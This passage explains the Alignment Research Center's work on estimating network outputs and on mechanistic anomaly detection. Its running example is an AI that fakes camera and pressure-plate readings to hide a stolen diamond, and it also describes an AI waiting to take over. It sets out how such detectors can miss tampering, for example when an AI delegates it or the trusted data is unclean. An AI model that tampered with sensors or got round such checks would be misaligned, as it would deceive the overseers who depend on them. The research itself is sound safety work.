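In 2025, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) turned to the more concrete goal of estimating a network's average output at least as accurately as random sampling does with the same amount of computation. *Competing with sampling* shows why knowing the network's structure could help. Suppose an output is catastrophic only if all three of certain conditions hold, each with a chance of one in a million. If researchers know from the network's structure that the conditions are independent, they can multiply the chances to get 10⁻¹⁸. Estimating the three chances separately takes about three million samples in total, while waiting for a catastrophe would take about 10¹⁸.

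ARC calls its conjecture the matching sampling principle. Let M(c, x) be the output of a network with weights θ, where c specifies a question about the network and x is a random input. Sampling answers the question by averaging the outputs for 1/ε² random inputs. The principle holds that some estimator G can do as well in about the same time, if it gets a suitable explanation π no more than a fixed multiple of the network's size:

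average over c of (G(θ, π, c, ε) − E[M(c, x)])² ≤ ε² × average over c of Var[M(c, x)]

The expectation and variance inside the averages are over x. The questions have to vary because otherwise π could contain the answer. G also has to be "mechanistic", which means its estimates can't rely on the assumption that unchecked inputs resemble checked ones. Suppose a crude argument suggests that a function with 1,048,576 possible inputs averages 0, but the function outputs 1 on all 100 inputs that G checks. Without a further explanation, G should estimate an average of about 0.0001, whereas sampling would give 1.

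A version called "train and explain" restores the parallel search. It requires every training procedure to have an explaining procedure that is given the same random choices and takes at most a fixed multiple of the training time. If explaining takes as long as training, the total computation doubles, which ARC considers a small sacrifice for avoiding a catastrophe.

ARC's clearest success so far is with networks that haven't been trained. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, studied multilayer perceptrons, which are simple networks made of successive layers of units. They gave the networks random weights and estimated their average outputs by cumulant propagation, without running any inputs through them. For networks of width n and fixed depth, the costs of reaching a mean squared error of about ε² grow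 as follows:

| Method | Computation |
|---|---|
| Random sampling | n²/ε² |
| Best cumulant method | n/ε² |

The proof covers only certain activation functions and sufficiently small errors. In experiments on networks with four hidden layers of 256 units, the method beat sampling across amounts of computation spanning seven orders of magnitude, and sometimes needed less than a hundredth as much computation as sampling. It did even better on rare events. *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (Hilton, 2026) reports that, with roughly the computation needed for N samples, the method's errors were sometimes under 30% for probabilities a hundred times smaller than 1/N, where sampling is essentially useless.

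These results are strong evidence that mechanistic estimates can beat sampling, but they don't test the search for explanations. A random network has learned nothing, so the explanation π can be empty. Hilton compares the result to the base case of a proof by induction, and trained networks to a much harder inductive step. ARC has since launched a public contest to improve these estimates, also on random networks, with at least $100,000 in prizes (*Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*).

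### How far the search has got

ARC has made some progress on two-layer networks in which only the second layer is trained. After training, complicated interactions between units may matter more than simple ones, so cumulant propagation can't safely ignore the complicated ones. The explanation has to include the missing information, which ARC believes it can collect during training. As of 2025, ARC had not worked out how to turn that information into an estimate efficiently enough in every case.

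Fully trained networks have been much harder, even tiny ones. The Alignment Research Center's *AlgZoo* is a collection of models with between 8 and 1,408 parameters, each trained on a simple task such as finding the position of the second-largest number in a list. ARC's results on three of them were:

| Parameters | Numbers in the list | Accuracy | How well ARC understands it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | About 99.99% | Fully |
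| 32 | 3 | 98.5% | More or less fully |
| 432 | 10 | 95.3% | Partly |

For the smallest model, ARC divided the possible inputs into regions and checked how the model behaves in each. From these checks it predicted an error rate of about one in 13,000, very close to the measured rate. The prediction relied on about 40 bits of surprising facts about the weights. ARC tests for full understanding by comparing this number with how much training had to get right, and it thinks the two are roughly equal. The number of regions grows exponentially with depth, so checking them one by one doesn't work for the 432-parameter model. For that model, ARC worked out what several of the 16 units approximately compute, including two that track the largest number so far, but it could not turn this into an estimate of the model's accuracy that was competitive with sampling.

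This is the most direct evidence on whether the search is feasible, and it's discouraging. But people did most of this work by hand, so it doesn't show that an automated search would fail. In the Alignment Research Center's (ARC's) June 2026 overview, Mike Winer admits that ARC doesn't fully understand a single non-trivial problem of identifying learned structure, and says continued failure on simple examples would be "a huge red flag". The overview lists mechanistic anomaly detection as optional, and it was still the newest post on ARC's blog in mid-November.

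Christiano had returned as ARC's executive director by August 2026. In *Returning to ARC*, he describes the plan as two bets. The first is that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation, which he thinks is very likely because mathematicians and physicists have eventually understood nearly every surprising result they could compute. The second, riskier bet is that finding an explanation isn't much harder than finding the phenomenon. He gives this bet, which is essentially the 2022 conjecture, less than even odds. He still refers readers to an old ARC post on defining goals by causes.

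Christiano gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes its researchers obsolete. Those goals include finding explanations automatically and applying the methods to models trained on real data. Matolcsi put the chance at roughly zero when he left. Both think small, well-defined computational tasks are a useful test, so their disagreement affects what to do next less than it might seem. Christiano says ARC will abandon any method that doesn't scale as well as training. He also says that if the plan is going to fail, there is a significant chance ARC will find out within six to twelve months.

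## Testing whether a new input has the same explanation

Suppose the search succeeds and the vault's owner has an explanation of why the predictor so often shows a safe diamond. That explanation is about the trusted data as a whole, but the owner has to judge one new plan.

In ARC's notation, f is 1 if the predicted video shows a diamond and 0 if it doesn't. The question about a new input x* is how much of f(x*) − E[f] comes from the reasons that make f vary on the trusted data D.

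In the toy network, suppose the "safe" unit A is on for half of the trusted inputs and the "screen" unit B for none, so E[f] is 0.5. The two units are never on together, so f is just A + B, and the difference splits into two parts:

f(x*) − E[f] = (A(x*) − 0.5) + (B(x*) − 0)

If a plan keeps the diamond safe, the right-hand side is 0.5 + 0, and the usual reason accounts for the whole difference. If a plan puts up a screen, the right-hand side is −0.5 + 1. The total is still 0.5, but the usual reason's contribution is negative and B more than offsets it.

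Dividing an effect among its causes like this is called attribution. It's easy here because the units add up. In late 2022, about a third of ARC's research was on what to do when they don't.

A real model will also have far more than two reasons. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) imagines a thousand rules of thumb for why images stay the same over time. Some of the reasons may be bad even if the trusted examples contain no tampering, because tampering can still have a small probability on inputs of that kind. In the Game of Life, for example, somebody could build a machine that makes the scientists think a glider has passed. ARC notes that such machines explain a tiny but nonzero part of the correlation between the sensors.

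### The rule

ARC's proposed test allows for this without requiring anyone to know which reasons are bad:

1. Find an explanation, π, of why the model often predicts a safe diamond on the trusted data.
2. Choose an allowance, ε, that is larger than the share of this behaviour that could be due to tampering or anything else bad.
3. Form sub-explanations by keeping some of the mechanisms in π and leaving out the rest. A sub-explanation is "plausibly good" if it still accounts for at least 1 − ε of the behaviour on the trusted data.
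4. When the model predicts a safe diamond on a new input, look for a plausibly good sub-explanation that doesn't cover it. If there is one, flag the input.

(In one reply under ARC's proposal, Christiano gives the last step the other way round, which would flag exactly the inputs that this rule passes. It looks like a slip, since the post itself and his other replies agree with the version above.)

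Suppose that each time the diamond appears on camera in the trusted data, it does so for only one of four reasons. The owner sets ε at 0.1%, so a plausibly good sub-explanation has to account for 99.9% of the appearances.

| Why the diamond appears | Share of appearances | Share still explained without this reason | Verdict on a new plan that relies on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody tries to steal it | 50% | 50% | Pass |
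| A lock keeps the robber out | 30% | 70% | Pass |
| A guard stops the robber | 19.95% | 80.05% | Pass |
| A screen hides the theft | 0.05% | 99.95% | Flag |

The owner's explanation still covers enough without the screen, but not without the guard. The labels in the left-hand column are only for the reader, and the verdicts would be the same if the reasons were numbered 1 to 4.

In this simple setting, the test flags any plan that relies on tampering, as long as ε is larger than the total share of bad reasons. The complete set of good reasons then accounts for at least 1 − ε of the behaviour, so it is one of the plausibly good sub-explanations, and it doesn't cover such a plan. The owner doesn't have to know which sub-explanation is the right one. The test also flags kinds of tampering that never occurred in the trusted data, because nothing in π covers them.

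In the interview with Filan, Xu describes the sign of an anomaly as a mismatch. Suppose the camera and the scale each misfire now and then, and both misfire together one time in a thousand. On the trusted data, you can assume they never misfire together and lose only a thousandth of your explanation. But if a plan makes both sensors misfire, the same assumption leaves you unable to explain any of what happened.

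The rule can also handle a decision that always came out the same way on the trusted data, like the AI's daily check of whether it was before day 50. In the discussion of ARC's proposal, Christiano suggests a sub-explanation that replaces such a decision with its average on that data, which is a constant. This sub-explanation explains the trusted behaviour just as well, but fails on an input where the decision comes out differently.

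### Choosing the allowance

Any allowance from 0.05% to just under 19.95% would give the same verdicts in the table. An allowance of 0.01% would change them, because a sub-explanation would then have to account for 99.99% of the appearances, and without the screen it accounts for only 99.95%. The owner therefore couldn't leave the screen out, and every plan that uses one would pass. An owner who sets the allowance too low because they overestimate how clean the data is gets no protection from this kind of tampering, which a search for good-looking video may well find.

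A different problem arises if the behaviour has 1,000 equally common reasons, each with a share of 0.1%. If ε is also 0.1%, the owner can leave out any one of them, so the rule flags every input, including ordinary ones from the trusted data. ARC's version has a billion equally important types of object permanence and an allowance of one in a billion. The rule then can't distinguish a diamond that appears safe because of "object permanence type 79927168" from one that appears safe because of sensor tampering.

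When each input has a single reason, the rule flags an input exactly when that reason's share is no more than ε. With N reasons, the rule can therefore flag at most N × ε of ordinary inputs. If ε is 0.1%, this limit is 0.4% for four reasons and 100% for a thousand. Christiano lists keeping the number of sub-explanations small enough to avoid false alarms as one of the steps that could fail.

ARC suggests two ways around the problem of many equal reasons. One is to make ε smaller. If ε were 0.05%, the owner couldn't leave out any of the thousand reasons, but would have to be sure that tampering made up less than 0.05% of the trusted behaviour.

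The other option is to ask the AI for a whole range of plans in which the diamond appears safe for roughly the usual mix of reasons. If a thousand plans use each of the thousand reasons once, leaving out one reason loses only a thousandth of the total, whereas leaving out a reason that all the plans share loses everything, which is much more suspicious. But a few tampering plans could go unnoticed in the mix, at about the rate at which tampering occurs in the trusted data.

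ARC calls these false alarms mild and "extremely manageable". That may be right if a few mechanisms produce most of a model's behaviour, as in the table, but ARC doesn't estimate how evenly a real model's behaviour is spread over its mechanisms.

The shares also depend on which behaviour people choose to explain. In the Alignment Research Center's glider example, a fuller explanation might give three reasons for the second sensor firing 100 steps after the first. One is a glider, another is coincidence, and the third is an "acorn", a small pattern that grows and spreads. (ARC isn't sure that an acorn can really do this.) Its illustrative rates give these shares:

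| Reason | Rate per timestep | Share of joint patterns | Share of the correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glider | 0.004% | 97.5% | 97.5 ÷ 97.524, or 99.975% |
| Coincidence | 0.0001% | 2.4% | None |
| Acorn | 0.000001% | 0.024% | 0.025% |

If the scientists try to explain 99.9% of the joint patterns, they have to include coincidence in the explanation, so the test doesn't flag coincidences. If they explain the correlation instead, gliders alone are enough to explain 99.9% of it, because coincidence contributes nothing to the correlation. The test then flags both coincidences and acorns.

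### Cutting the explanation too finely

So far, the explanation has come already divided into mechanisms. If people may divide it however they like, the rule flags everything.

Suppose an ordinary glider sets off both sensors. Somewhere on the grid, far from its path, four particular cells also happened to be live at the start. A tenth of all cells start out live, so those four are all live in only 0.01% of grids. The scientists could split the glider argument in two:

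- Sometimes those four cells are all live, and a glider travels from one sensor to the other.
- Sometimes those four cells are not all live, and a glider travels from one sensor to the other.

The version in which the four cells aren't all live accounts for 99.99% of what the glider argument explained, above the 99.9% threshold. But it doesn't cover the new case, so the scientists have to flag it. Every large grid has four live cells somewhere, so by the same reasoning they would have to flag every glider. Likewise, the vault's owner could explain the trusted data by saying that locks keep robbers out except when a plan uses exactly 107 motor commands, and then flag a harmless plan because it uses 107.

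In ordinary logic, you can prove that Y is common by proving that X is common and that X implies Y, even if your proof that X implies Y never uses X. ARC therefore needs the choice of a sub-explanation to work like picking terms from a sum, rather than like training a classifier that can arbitrarily label individual cases good or bad.

The Alignment Research Center has two ideas for building this into the structure of explanations. One is to ignore assumptions that an argument doesn't use. The argument that a glider crosses empty space works whatever state the four distant cells are in. If it includes the assumption "those four cells are not all live" but never uses it, the argument should still cover a grid in which all four are live. This seems right for the glider, but it requires a test for whether an argument really uses an assumption. Somebody could add a pointless step about the four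 cells, and a crude test would count the assumption as used.

ARC's other idea is to find one explanation, π, and allow only subsets of it. If π contains nothing about the four cells, no subset of it can contain the claim that they aren't all live. Christiano prefers this version for now, although he would consider testing against every possible explanation if that didn't cause false alarms.

Using subsets makes the rule depend heavily on how π is written. If π contains a thousand needless special cases, the owner again has a thousand small reasons and constant false alarms. If π is too coarse, it might treat "the picture will show a diamond" as a single mechanism, as a probe that reads only unit C does. Then π would have no separate part for the screen that a subset could leave out.

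In one of ARC's borderline cases, a glider hits some debris and starts to fall apart, then hits more debris that happens to repair it. ARC expects its test to reject this as a glider unless that kind of crash is common or there is some general reason why gliders survive many kinds of crash. If there is a general reason, π could cover all the crashes with one mechanism, and that mechanism's share might be too large for it to be left out.

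### Taking the simplest explanation instead

A special case makes an explanation longer, so another option is to look for the simplest explanation that accounts for most of the behaviour and check whether it covers the new input. The simplest explanation of the glider correlation wouldn't need to include four distant cells, and it might leave out acorns too. ARC originally hoped, in 2021, that this approach would work. It still thinks the approach works better than other ways of favouring an honest reporter, but doesn't think it always works, and has stopped focusing on it.

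Penalizing an explanation's length, as the earlier formula does, would build in this preference. Christiano and colleagues say that a similar penalty, "surprise accounting", wouldn't stop a selective argument from misleading the estimator but would help people search for better arguments.

The difficulty is deciding how much of the model's behaviour an explanation should leave out to stay simple. *MAD Agenda*, a set of informal research notes, proposes a complexity penalty to keep an explanation to one mechanism, but leaves open how to balance simplicity against accounting for the behaviour. For a model that sometimes acts weird, "the model normally acts normally" is a simpler but worse explanation than "the model normally acts normally but sometimes acts weird".

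More data can shift this balance in the wrong direction. Suppose it takes 200 bits to describe how an acorn sets off both sensors, and including that description makes each acorn case 10 bits less surprising. If the score adds up the surprise over all the examples, an explanation that includes acorns scores better once there are more than 20 such cases. A bigger dataset with the same small proportion of tampering could likewise make tampering part of the best explanation. ARC's rule avoids this because it uses proportions and tests whether any good enough sub-explanation fails to cover the input, rather than testing only the best one.

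### Carrying out the search

Charlie Steiner, commenting on ARC's proposal, thought that the owner might need a second AI to judge whether the first was reasoning in the usual way, then a third to check the second. Christiano replied that there isn't supposed to be a second AI. Finding an explanation, and then finding a sub-explanation that works on the trusted data but fails on the new input, are both problems in NP, meaning that a solution is easy to check once found, so it doesn't matter much whether people trust whatever found it.

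Searching for a sub-explanation is a good way to justify flagging an input, but not passing one. If the search finds a sub-explanation that justifies a flag, anyone can check it. If it finds none, either none exists or the search was too weak. The second possibility matters more because it lets tampering through.

When each input has one reason, the search is trivial because the owner only has to check whether that reason's share is within the allowance. The search is harder when several reasons contribute to one prediction. ARC's rule then gives a score, the smallest part of the prediction that any plausibly good sub-explanation accounts for. If the contributions simply add up, finding this score is a version of the knapsack problem, for which good approximate methods exist. Each reason has a weight, its share of the trusted behaviour, and a value, its contribution to the new prediction.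 The task is to leave out reasons with as much total value as possible while keeping their total weight at or below ε.

Nobody has a comparable method for explanations whose parts interact. In the Alignment Research Center's 2026 overview, Winer writes that he can't begin to articulate how mechanistic anomaly detection would work, and doesn't get the sense that anyone else at ARC can either. The arithmetic in the tables is sound, but it requires a list of reasons and their shares, and nobody can yet extract these from a large network.

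The detector from Keenan and colleagues doesn't need such a list, because it compares the new input with individual trusted examples, but it also has the problem of many reasons. Suppose a classifier recognises ten kinds of object, and the trusted set has equal numbers of each. A normal picture of an aeroplane might have a correlation of 0.8 with other aeroplanes and 0.1 with everything else, for an average of 0.17. An anomalous picture with a correlation of 0.17 with everything would have the same average.

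For image classifiers, Keenan and colleagues therefore average within each class and take the highest result, which would be 0.8 for the normal picture and 0.17 for the anomalous one. A normal input then only has to share its mechanism with some of the trusted data. This is less cautious than ARC's rule, which rejects an input if any good enough explanation fails to cover it. The detector accepts an input if any group of trusted examples matches it. If one of those groups consisted of tampering, the detector would accept further tampering of the same kind, whereas ARC's rule would reject it as long as the group was small enough.

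### "For the normal reason" and "for any reason"

Even a perfect version of the rule might test for slightly the wrong thing. Xu says in the interview with Filan that the diamond should appear on camera for the normal reason, but that it can be in the vault for any reason. The owner cares whether the camera is showing a real diamond, and doesn't mind how the AI kept it there.

The rule as stated doesn't separate the two, because an explanation of the picture can include everything that led to it. The Alignment Research Center illustrates this with an example in which people must explain 99.9999% of the correlation between strawberries' shape, colour, seeds and flavour. Somebody reads a strawberry's genome, synthesises a copy of the genome, grows a plant from it and picks the fruit. The genes produce the fruit in the ordinary way, but they occur together because a machine copied them, and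 people can explain almost all ordinary strawberries without mentioning such machines. The test would therefore reject the fruit, though most people would probably call it a strawberry.

In Filan's example, the AI protected diamonds during training by building walls. Then a devil appears at the vault and will leave the diamond alone only if the AI beats him at chess. Xu agrees that winning a chess game is probably a different mechanism from building walls, and calls this the main problem with inputs unlike the trusted ones.

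Xu illustrates the choice with five levers, each of which costs a dollar to pull. Pulling the first three builds a wall that stops a robber. The fourth turns on one sensor and the fifth the other, whether or not the diamond is there. Tampering costs two dollars and the wall costs three, so a search for the cheapest way to make both sensors report a diamond will find tampering. If the trusted data contained no robbers, it contained no walls to stop them either, so the rule flags both plans. Xu hopes to separate them with an added condition that uses the two sensors, but without it the AI can't take either action.

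## When a good outcome comes about in a new way

The wall in Xu's lever example is a case of benign novelty, a good outcome that comes about in a way that never occurred in the trusted data. ARC considers these false alarms much more severe than those that arise when a behaviour has many equally common reasons. A smaller allowance doesn't help, because a new defence and a new kind of tampering both have a share of zero in the trusted data.

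### Three routes to a safe-looking diamond

Christiano draws a graph of three ways the diamond can come to look safe. In the first, nobody tries to steal it. In the second, somebody tries and the AI stops them with a clever defence. The diamond is safe in both cases, so it looks normal on camera and presses on the plate beneath it as usual. In the third, a robber takes the diamond and tampers with both sensors so that their readings still look normal.

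If the trusted data contains no robberies, an explanation can leave out both clever defences and tampering, so the rule flags any plan that relies on either. Christiano worries that the detector may work "too well" and flag a creative defence as readily as a faked video.

The owner could stage some robberies and add them to the trusted data. If guards stop the robber in a fifth of the trusted cases, later plans that use guards will pass. A plan to build a wall still won't pass. The owner can only add defences that people understand well enough to check, but much of the value of a very capable AI would come from defences that people hadn't thought of.

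The Alignment Research Center's Game of Life example of this problem is the glider gun, a pattern that produces one glider after another. Each glider passes the first sensor and then the second in the usual way. But the explanation from the trusted data also includes how gliders form, by chance in the random starting grid, and a gun's gliders don't form that way. The detector therefore flags them, as an anomaly detector should, even though the scientists wanted it to detect gliders.

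Trusted examples of glider guns could fix this, but they might not be available. Guns may only ever appear in worlds where some complex AI builds them, and such an AI could also tamper with the sensors in ways that fool whoever labels the examples. ARC says that a detector with this fault might still be useful but wouldn't solve ELK.

### Are the unusual cases the ones that matter?

Vaniver, a reader who commented on ARC's proposal, thought that the important cases are typically ones where we want things done for unusual reasons, which would make this a central obstacle. If an AI designs a drug for a currently incurable cancer, nobody can check that it works "for the normal reason", because there are no earlier cures to compare it with. Vaniver saw a possible solution, since there is something like a normal reason for a patient to be healthy. But that might not help with a design for a Dyson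 sphere, a hypothetical structure that surrounds a star to collect its energy.

Christiano agreed that people want the patient to appear on camera for the normal reason but don't need the patient to stay healthy for the normal reason. He was more confident that ARC had chosen the right problem than that its way of separating the two would work. He argued that ELK and deceptive models were already hard without any novelty, and that nobody was likely to get far with novel cases before solving the simpler ones.

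ARC's original post gives three reasons to pursue the approach despite these false alarms. The first and least important is that an AI restricted to familiar mechanisms could still do better than people. It might combine ordinary locks and guards in a plan too complicated for any human to follow, and the plan would not raise an alarm as long as the diamond appeared on camera for the usual reason. That would be useful for guarding a vault, but it doesn't help with Vaniver's cancer drug. Christiano adds that how far people could push such an AI depends on how its thinking is organised.

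Another reason is that some uses can tolerate these alarms. To catch a model that suddenly turns on its users, people could flag everything unfamiliar and inspect it closely. This works only where close inspection shows whether something is wrong, and ELK is about cases where it may not. Christiano gives the most weight to the remaining reason, that the method may be fixable.

A looser idea of "the same mechanism" won't solve this problem. In the interview with Filan, Xu imagines a meteor heading for Earth. People want the AI to take drastic, unprecedented action to deflect it, but they don't want the AI to use the distraction to rebel. Filan couldn't see what notion of mechanism would allow the first and not the second. Someone learning chess reasons much as they did in other board games, if you describe the reasoning abstractly enough. But at that level of abstraction, when an AI that has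 always been waiting for a chance to take over finally acts, it is also doing what it always did.

Xu's answer is to ask only whether a real diamond is producing the readings, however the AI kept it safe.

### Requiring each reading, then asking about both

The owner can ask this by using the diamond's safety, which is the last step shared by the causal chains that lead to the camera and pressure plate readings. ARC calls this step the latest common cause of the two readings. Walls, guards and the absence of robbers come earlier in the chains.

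The owner searches for explanations that meet three conditions:

- They account for nearly all of the agreement between the camera and the plate on the trusted data.
- They account for the camera's normal reading on the new input.
- They account for the plate's normal reading on the new input.

The owner then checks whether every such explanation also accounts for the two sensors agreeing on the new input. If even one doesn't, the detector flags the input.

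Without the conditions about the separate readings, the owner could leave the wall out of the explanation, as before. With them, an explanation has to include the wall, because otherwise it would predict an empty pedestal. Christiano sketches which links an explanation could keep and which it could drop:

| Link | Keep or drop | Why |
|---|---|---|
| No theft makes the diamond safe | Keep | The trusted data depends on it |
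| A clever defence makes the diamond safe | Keep | Needed for each reading when the plan uses a new defence |
| A safe diamond makes the camera look good, and likewise the plate | Keep | Needed for the trusted data and for a new defence |
| Changes in whether the diamond is safe make the sensors agree | Keep | This produces nearly all of the agreement on the trusted data |
| Tampering makes the camera look good, and likewise the plate | Keep | Needed for each reading when the plan tampers |
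| Changes in whether anyone tampers make the sensors agree | Drop | This produces almost none of the agreement on the trusted data |

In Xu's example, the three levers that build a wall now pass. The wall keeps the diamond safe, and the trusted data already requires the explanation to include the fact that a safe diamond makes the sensors agree, so the explanation necessarily covers the agreement. The two levers that switch on the sensors directly don't pass. An explanation has to include the fact that each lever turns on its own sensor, but it can leave out what happens when somebody pulls both.

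That last step sounds absurd, as Xu admits. If you have explained why the camera looks good and why the plate looks good, you seem to have explained why both do. The proposal needs a kind of explanation in which explaining each one separately doesn't automatically explain both together. Covariance propagation has something like this property, because it lists the covariance of two quantities separately from their averages and assumes it is zero unless it is listed.

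### A version with numbers

A covariance describes how two quantities vary together over many inputs, but the owner has only one new input. The Alignment Research Center says it is unclear what the correlation between two sensors means on a single example, though it thinks cumulant propagation can make sense of it. A small calculation shows one way this could work.

Let S be 1 if the diamond is safe and 0 if it's gone. Let K be 1 if somebody fakes the camera's reading, and W be 1 if somebody fakes the plate's. Nobody fakes anything while the diamond is safe, so the camera reads S + K and the plate reads S + W. On the trusted data, the diamond is there half the time and fakes almost never occur, so each sensor averages 0.5. The covariance is the average of the two sensors' deviations from 0.5, multiplied together. You can calculate the same product for a single input. Writing s for S − 0.5,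 it is:

(s + K)(s + W) = s² + s(K + W) + KW

| Part of the product | Trusted data, on average | New wall | Both sensors faked |
|---|---|---|---|
| s² | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| s(K + W) | About 0 | 0 | −1 |
| KW | About 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The totals are the same because both sensors report a diamond in each case. The explanation has to keep s², which accounts for all the agreement on the trusted data. When somebody has faked both sensors, the explanation also has to include K and W, which adds the middle term. Otherwise it would wrongly predict that both sensors report an empty pedestal. The owner can drop only KW, but then the total falls to −0.75 and the explanation no longer accounts for the agreement. Dropping KW makes no difference in the case of the wall.

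The result depends on treating "the diamond is safe" as a single step. Suppose the owner could split S into N, for no theft, and D, for a clever defence. If n is N − 0.5, then s² becomes n² + 2nD + D². For the new wall, these terms are 0.25, −1 and 1, the same values as for tampering. If the owner could drop D², the detector would flag the wall too.

The wall differs from tampering because a defence affects both sensors through the same step as the absence of theft does. If a predictor worked out the wall's effects on the camera and the plate separately, with no shared step for the diamond, the detector would have no way to tell the wall from tampering. Christiano expects real models to have a much richer set of relationships than one camera and one plate, which should make the right step easier to find. But that is a hope about how models represent the world, and the calculation isn't evidence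 for or against it.

### Other common causes

Tampering can have a common cause too. Filan suggested that if the AI is good at getting what it wants, then "the AI wanted it to look as though the diamond was there" explains both readings. Xu replied that the AI's wanting something doesn't make it happen, so the explanation still has to include how the AI manipulated each sensor. Xu found this part confusing, and thought it became simpler if the method examined only a predictor, without the system that chooses actions.

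Christiano's list of links gives a better answer. Even if one decision causes both fakes, an explanation can leave out the link from tampering to agreement because that link hardly mattered on the trusted data. The repair therefore depends on clean data as much as the original rule did. If an AI had often faked both sensors in the trusted data, the owner would have to keep the link, and later fakes would not be flagged.

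The Alignment Research Center (ARC) guesses that the detector would flag a case where one glider sets off the first sensor and another sets off the second, and a case where a glider hits debris but a new glider forms nearby and carries on. ARC hopes the detector would not flag gliders from a gun, or a glider that gets through only because a machine clears the debris in front of it. That last glider is more likely to avoid a flag if the scientists define gliders by the exact 100-step delay between the sensors, because its ordinary motion still produces that delay.

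The same method should recognise a real strawberry even if an AI had to fight a complicated military campaign to protect the convoy delivering it. It should also accept a strawberry picked by a robot, even if only people picked strawberries in the trusted data. But if the robot smashed the strawberry on the way and rebuilt it to look the same, the detector should normally flag it, because the strawberry would have the right colour and shape for a different reason. Christiano first saw it as a fault that the method would reject a perfect atomic copy. He later decided that rejecting it was right, because someone who asks an AI to move them across town doesn't want it to kill them and build a copy at the destination.

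Better sensors can also be new but harmless. Filan asked whether the detector would flag an anomaly if the AI made the people watching the cameras healthier or more attentive. As a fallback, Xu suggested that people make such improvements themselves, gradually. If the owner adds a sixth camera to five old ones, the detector ignores the new camera's readings at first. The owner uses the old cameras to collect clean data that includes the sixth, then redefines normal readings using all six. Replacing every camera at once would leave no old ones to check the new ones against. Xu hadn't thought this through and considered it mostly outside the scope of the current work.

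ARC never made the two-sensor proposal precise. In its 2022 post, ARC said it had mostly set the idea aside until it understood explanations and attribution better. About a week later, it wrote that it couldn't really evaluate the proposal and was "just not sure if it will work". Roger and colleagues have since used a similar intuition in a practical method called exclusion fine-tuning, which doesn't need a formal explanation.

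### Nanobots

Matolcsi doubts that any boundary based on examples will fall in the right place. In his scenario, the trusted data contains no nanobots. A robber then builds a swarm of them, which starts to carry off the diamond. The AI builds its own swarm and shoots down the robber's, and the diamond drops back into place before it leaves the vault. It is unclear whether the diamond stayed there for the usual reason. Matolcsi finds it hard to believe that a detector could accept this battle as normal, despite its unfamiliar physics, and still flag a faked camera.

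His colleagues agreed that a detector relying only on examples would probably flag the nanobots, but, as with the new drill, they expected such alarms to be rarer than he did. The frequency matters because an owner can stop and investigate one false alarm a year, but fifty a day will soon lead people to ignore the detector or switch it off.

ARC needs an answer even if such cases are rare, because it wants a method that works in the worst case. In a 2025 comment on *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, an ARC researcher listed false positives in mechanistic anomaly detection among the objections that seemed most serious. The researcher added that Christiano still seemed to think ARC could resolve them.

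### Half-finished tampering

By the time Matolcsi wrote about ARC's plans in 2025, ARC had a different proposal for handling benign novelty, which he thinks grew out of the two-sensor proposal. It uses the fact that tampering is fragile. Carrying out only part of a plan to fake several sensors may make them contradict one another, whereas carrying out only part of an honest plan to protect the diamond may lose the diamond but won't make the sensors disagree.

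Suppose a robber will get in through the door or the window unless the AI secures both. An honest plan locks the door and bars the window. A tampering plan lets the robber in, plays old footage to the camera and puts a weight on the plate. Here is what the camera and the plate would report if the AI carried out only some of each plan:

| Actions carried out | Honest plan: camera / plate | Tampering plan: camera / plate |
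|---|---|---|
| Both | Diamond / diamond | Diamond / diamond |
| Only the lock or the footage | Gone / gone | Diamond / gone |
| Only the bar or the weight | Gone / gone | Gone / diamond |
| Neither | Gone / gone | Gone / gone |

The owner never has to carry out these partial plans, because the predictor forecasts what the sensors would show for each. The owner rejects the full plan if the sensors would disagree under any of the partial ones. This should work even for defences that nobody has seen before. For example, if the AI sends only half of its nanobots, the robber may escape with the diamond, but the camera and the plate will both show that it's gone.

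Matolcsi considers this a clever idea that might be useful in some cases, but he has four objections.

One problem is that nobody has a good way to remove part of a plan. If the AI wrote its plans in English, people could delete half the sentences, but in the ELK setting the plans are in a form people can't read. People could still make crude deletions, or add random noise to the AI's activations and look for signs of deception, which researchers sometimes call "getting the AI drunk". Matolcsi supports such experiments but doesn't see what they have to do with ARC's explanations.

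As Matolcsi understands it, ARC hoped that a good explanation would make the deletions more principled by letting the owner remove some of the reasons why the plan works, instead of some of its actions. As far as he knows, ARC never explored how to do this, and its work on anomaly detection kept to the older question of whether a model acts for unusual reasons. He also can't tell what removing a reason would do. An explanation of an honest defence relies on background facts such as gravity, and the picture might well become incoherent without them. For example, a weightless diamond could still appear on camera but wouldn't press on the plate. The test would then flag an honest plan because the owner removed the wrong kind of reason. Matolcsi says he may have misunderstood this version, since most of ARC's discussions were about deleting actions.

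Another objection is that there are too many combinations to check. A plan with 20 actions has 1,048,576 possible subsets, and each further action doubles the number. Matolcsi isn't very worried about this, and simple cases support him. If every action in a tampering plan is essential to faking one sensor or the other, removing any single action will expose the tampering, so a plan with 20 actions needs at most 20 checks. The search would be harder if the plan had a spare way of faking each sensor, because removing one action would change nothing and the owner would have to find the right pair to remove.

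The other two objections are about plans that would get the wrong verdict even if the owner could check every subset. An AI could delegate the tampering by hiring people or building another AI to do it. If this delegation is a single action, removing it removes both fakes and keeping it keeps both, so the sensors never contradict each other and the plan passes.

Removing parts of the explanation might help here, because "the crew will fake the camera" and "the crew will fake the plate" would be separate parts. But the explanation might contain only the teleological claim that the crew does what the AI wants, which can't distinguish honest work from tampering. In his 2026 reply on *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, Christiano agreed that relying on such explanations is dangerous when an AI builds another AI. He said that even an aligned AI might be unsure whether its successor was aligned, and that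 ARC's plan doesn't guarantee that the successor will be. That limit is reasonable, but the vault's owner still needs a way to catch an AI that hires someone else to fake the sensors.

The last objection is that a robber might attack the sensors too. Suppose the robber plans to steal the diamond and fake both readings to hide the theft. An honest AI guards the diamond, the camera and the plate. If the owner imagines the AI guarding only the plate, the robber takes the diamond and fakes the camera, so the camera shows a diamond and the plate shows that it's gone. The test then rejects the honest plan. A competent robber has good reason to fake the sensors, so the test could reject the plans that protect the vault best. ARC acknowledged this weakness and, as of 2025, had no solution. Matolcsi thought it was fairly serious, though he was more worried that nobody knew how to implement any part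 of the proposal.

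## Cases where two mechanisms might be impossible to tell apart

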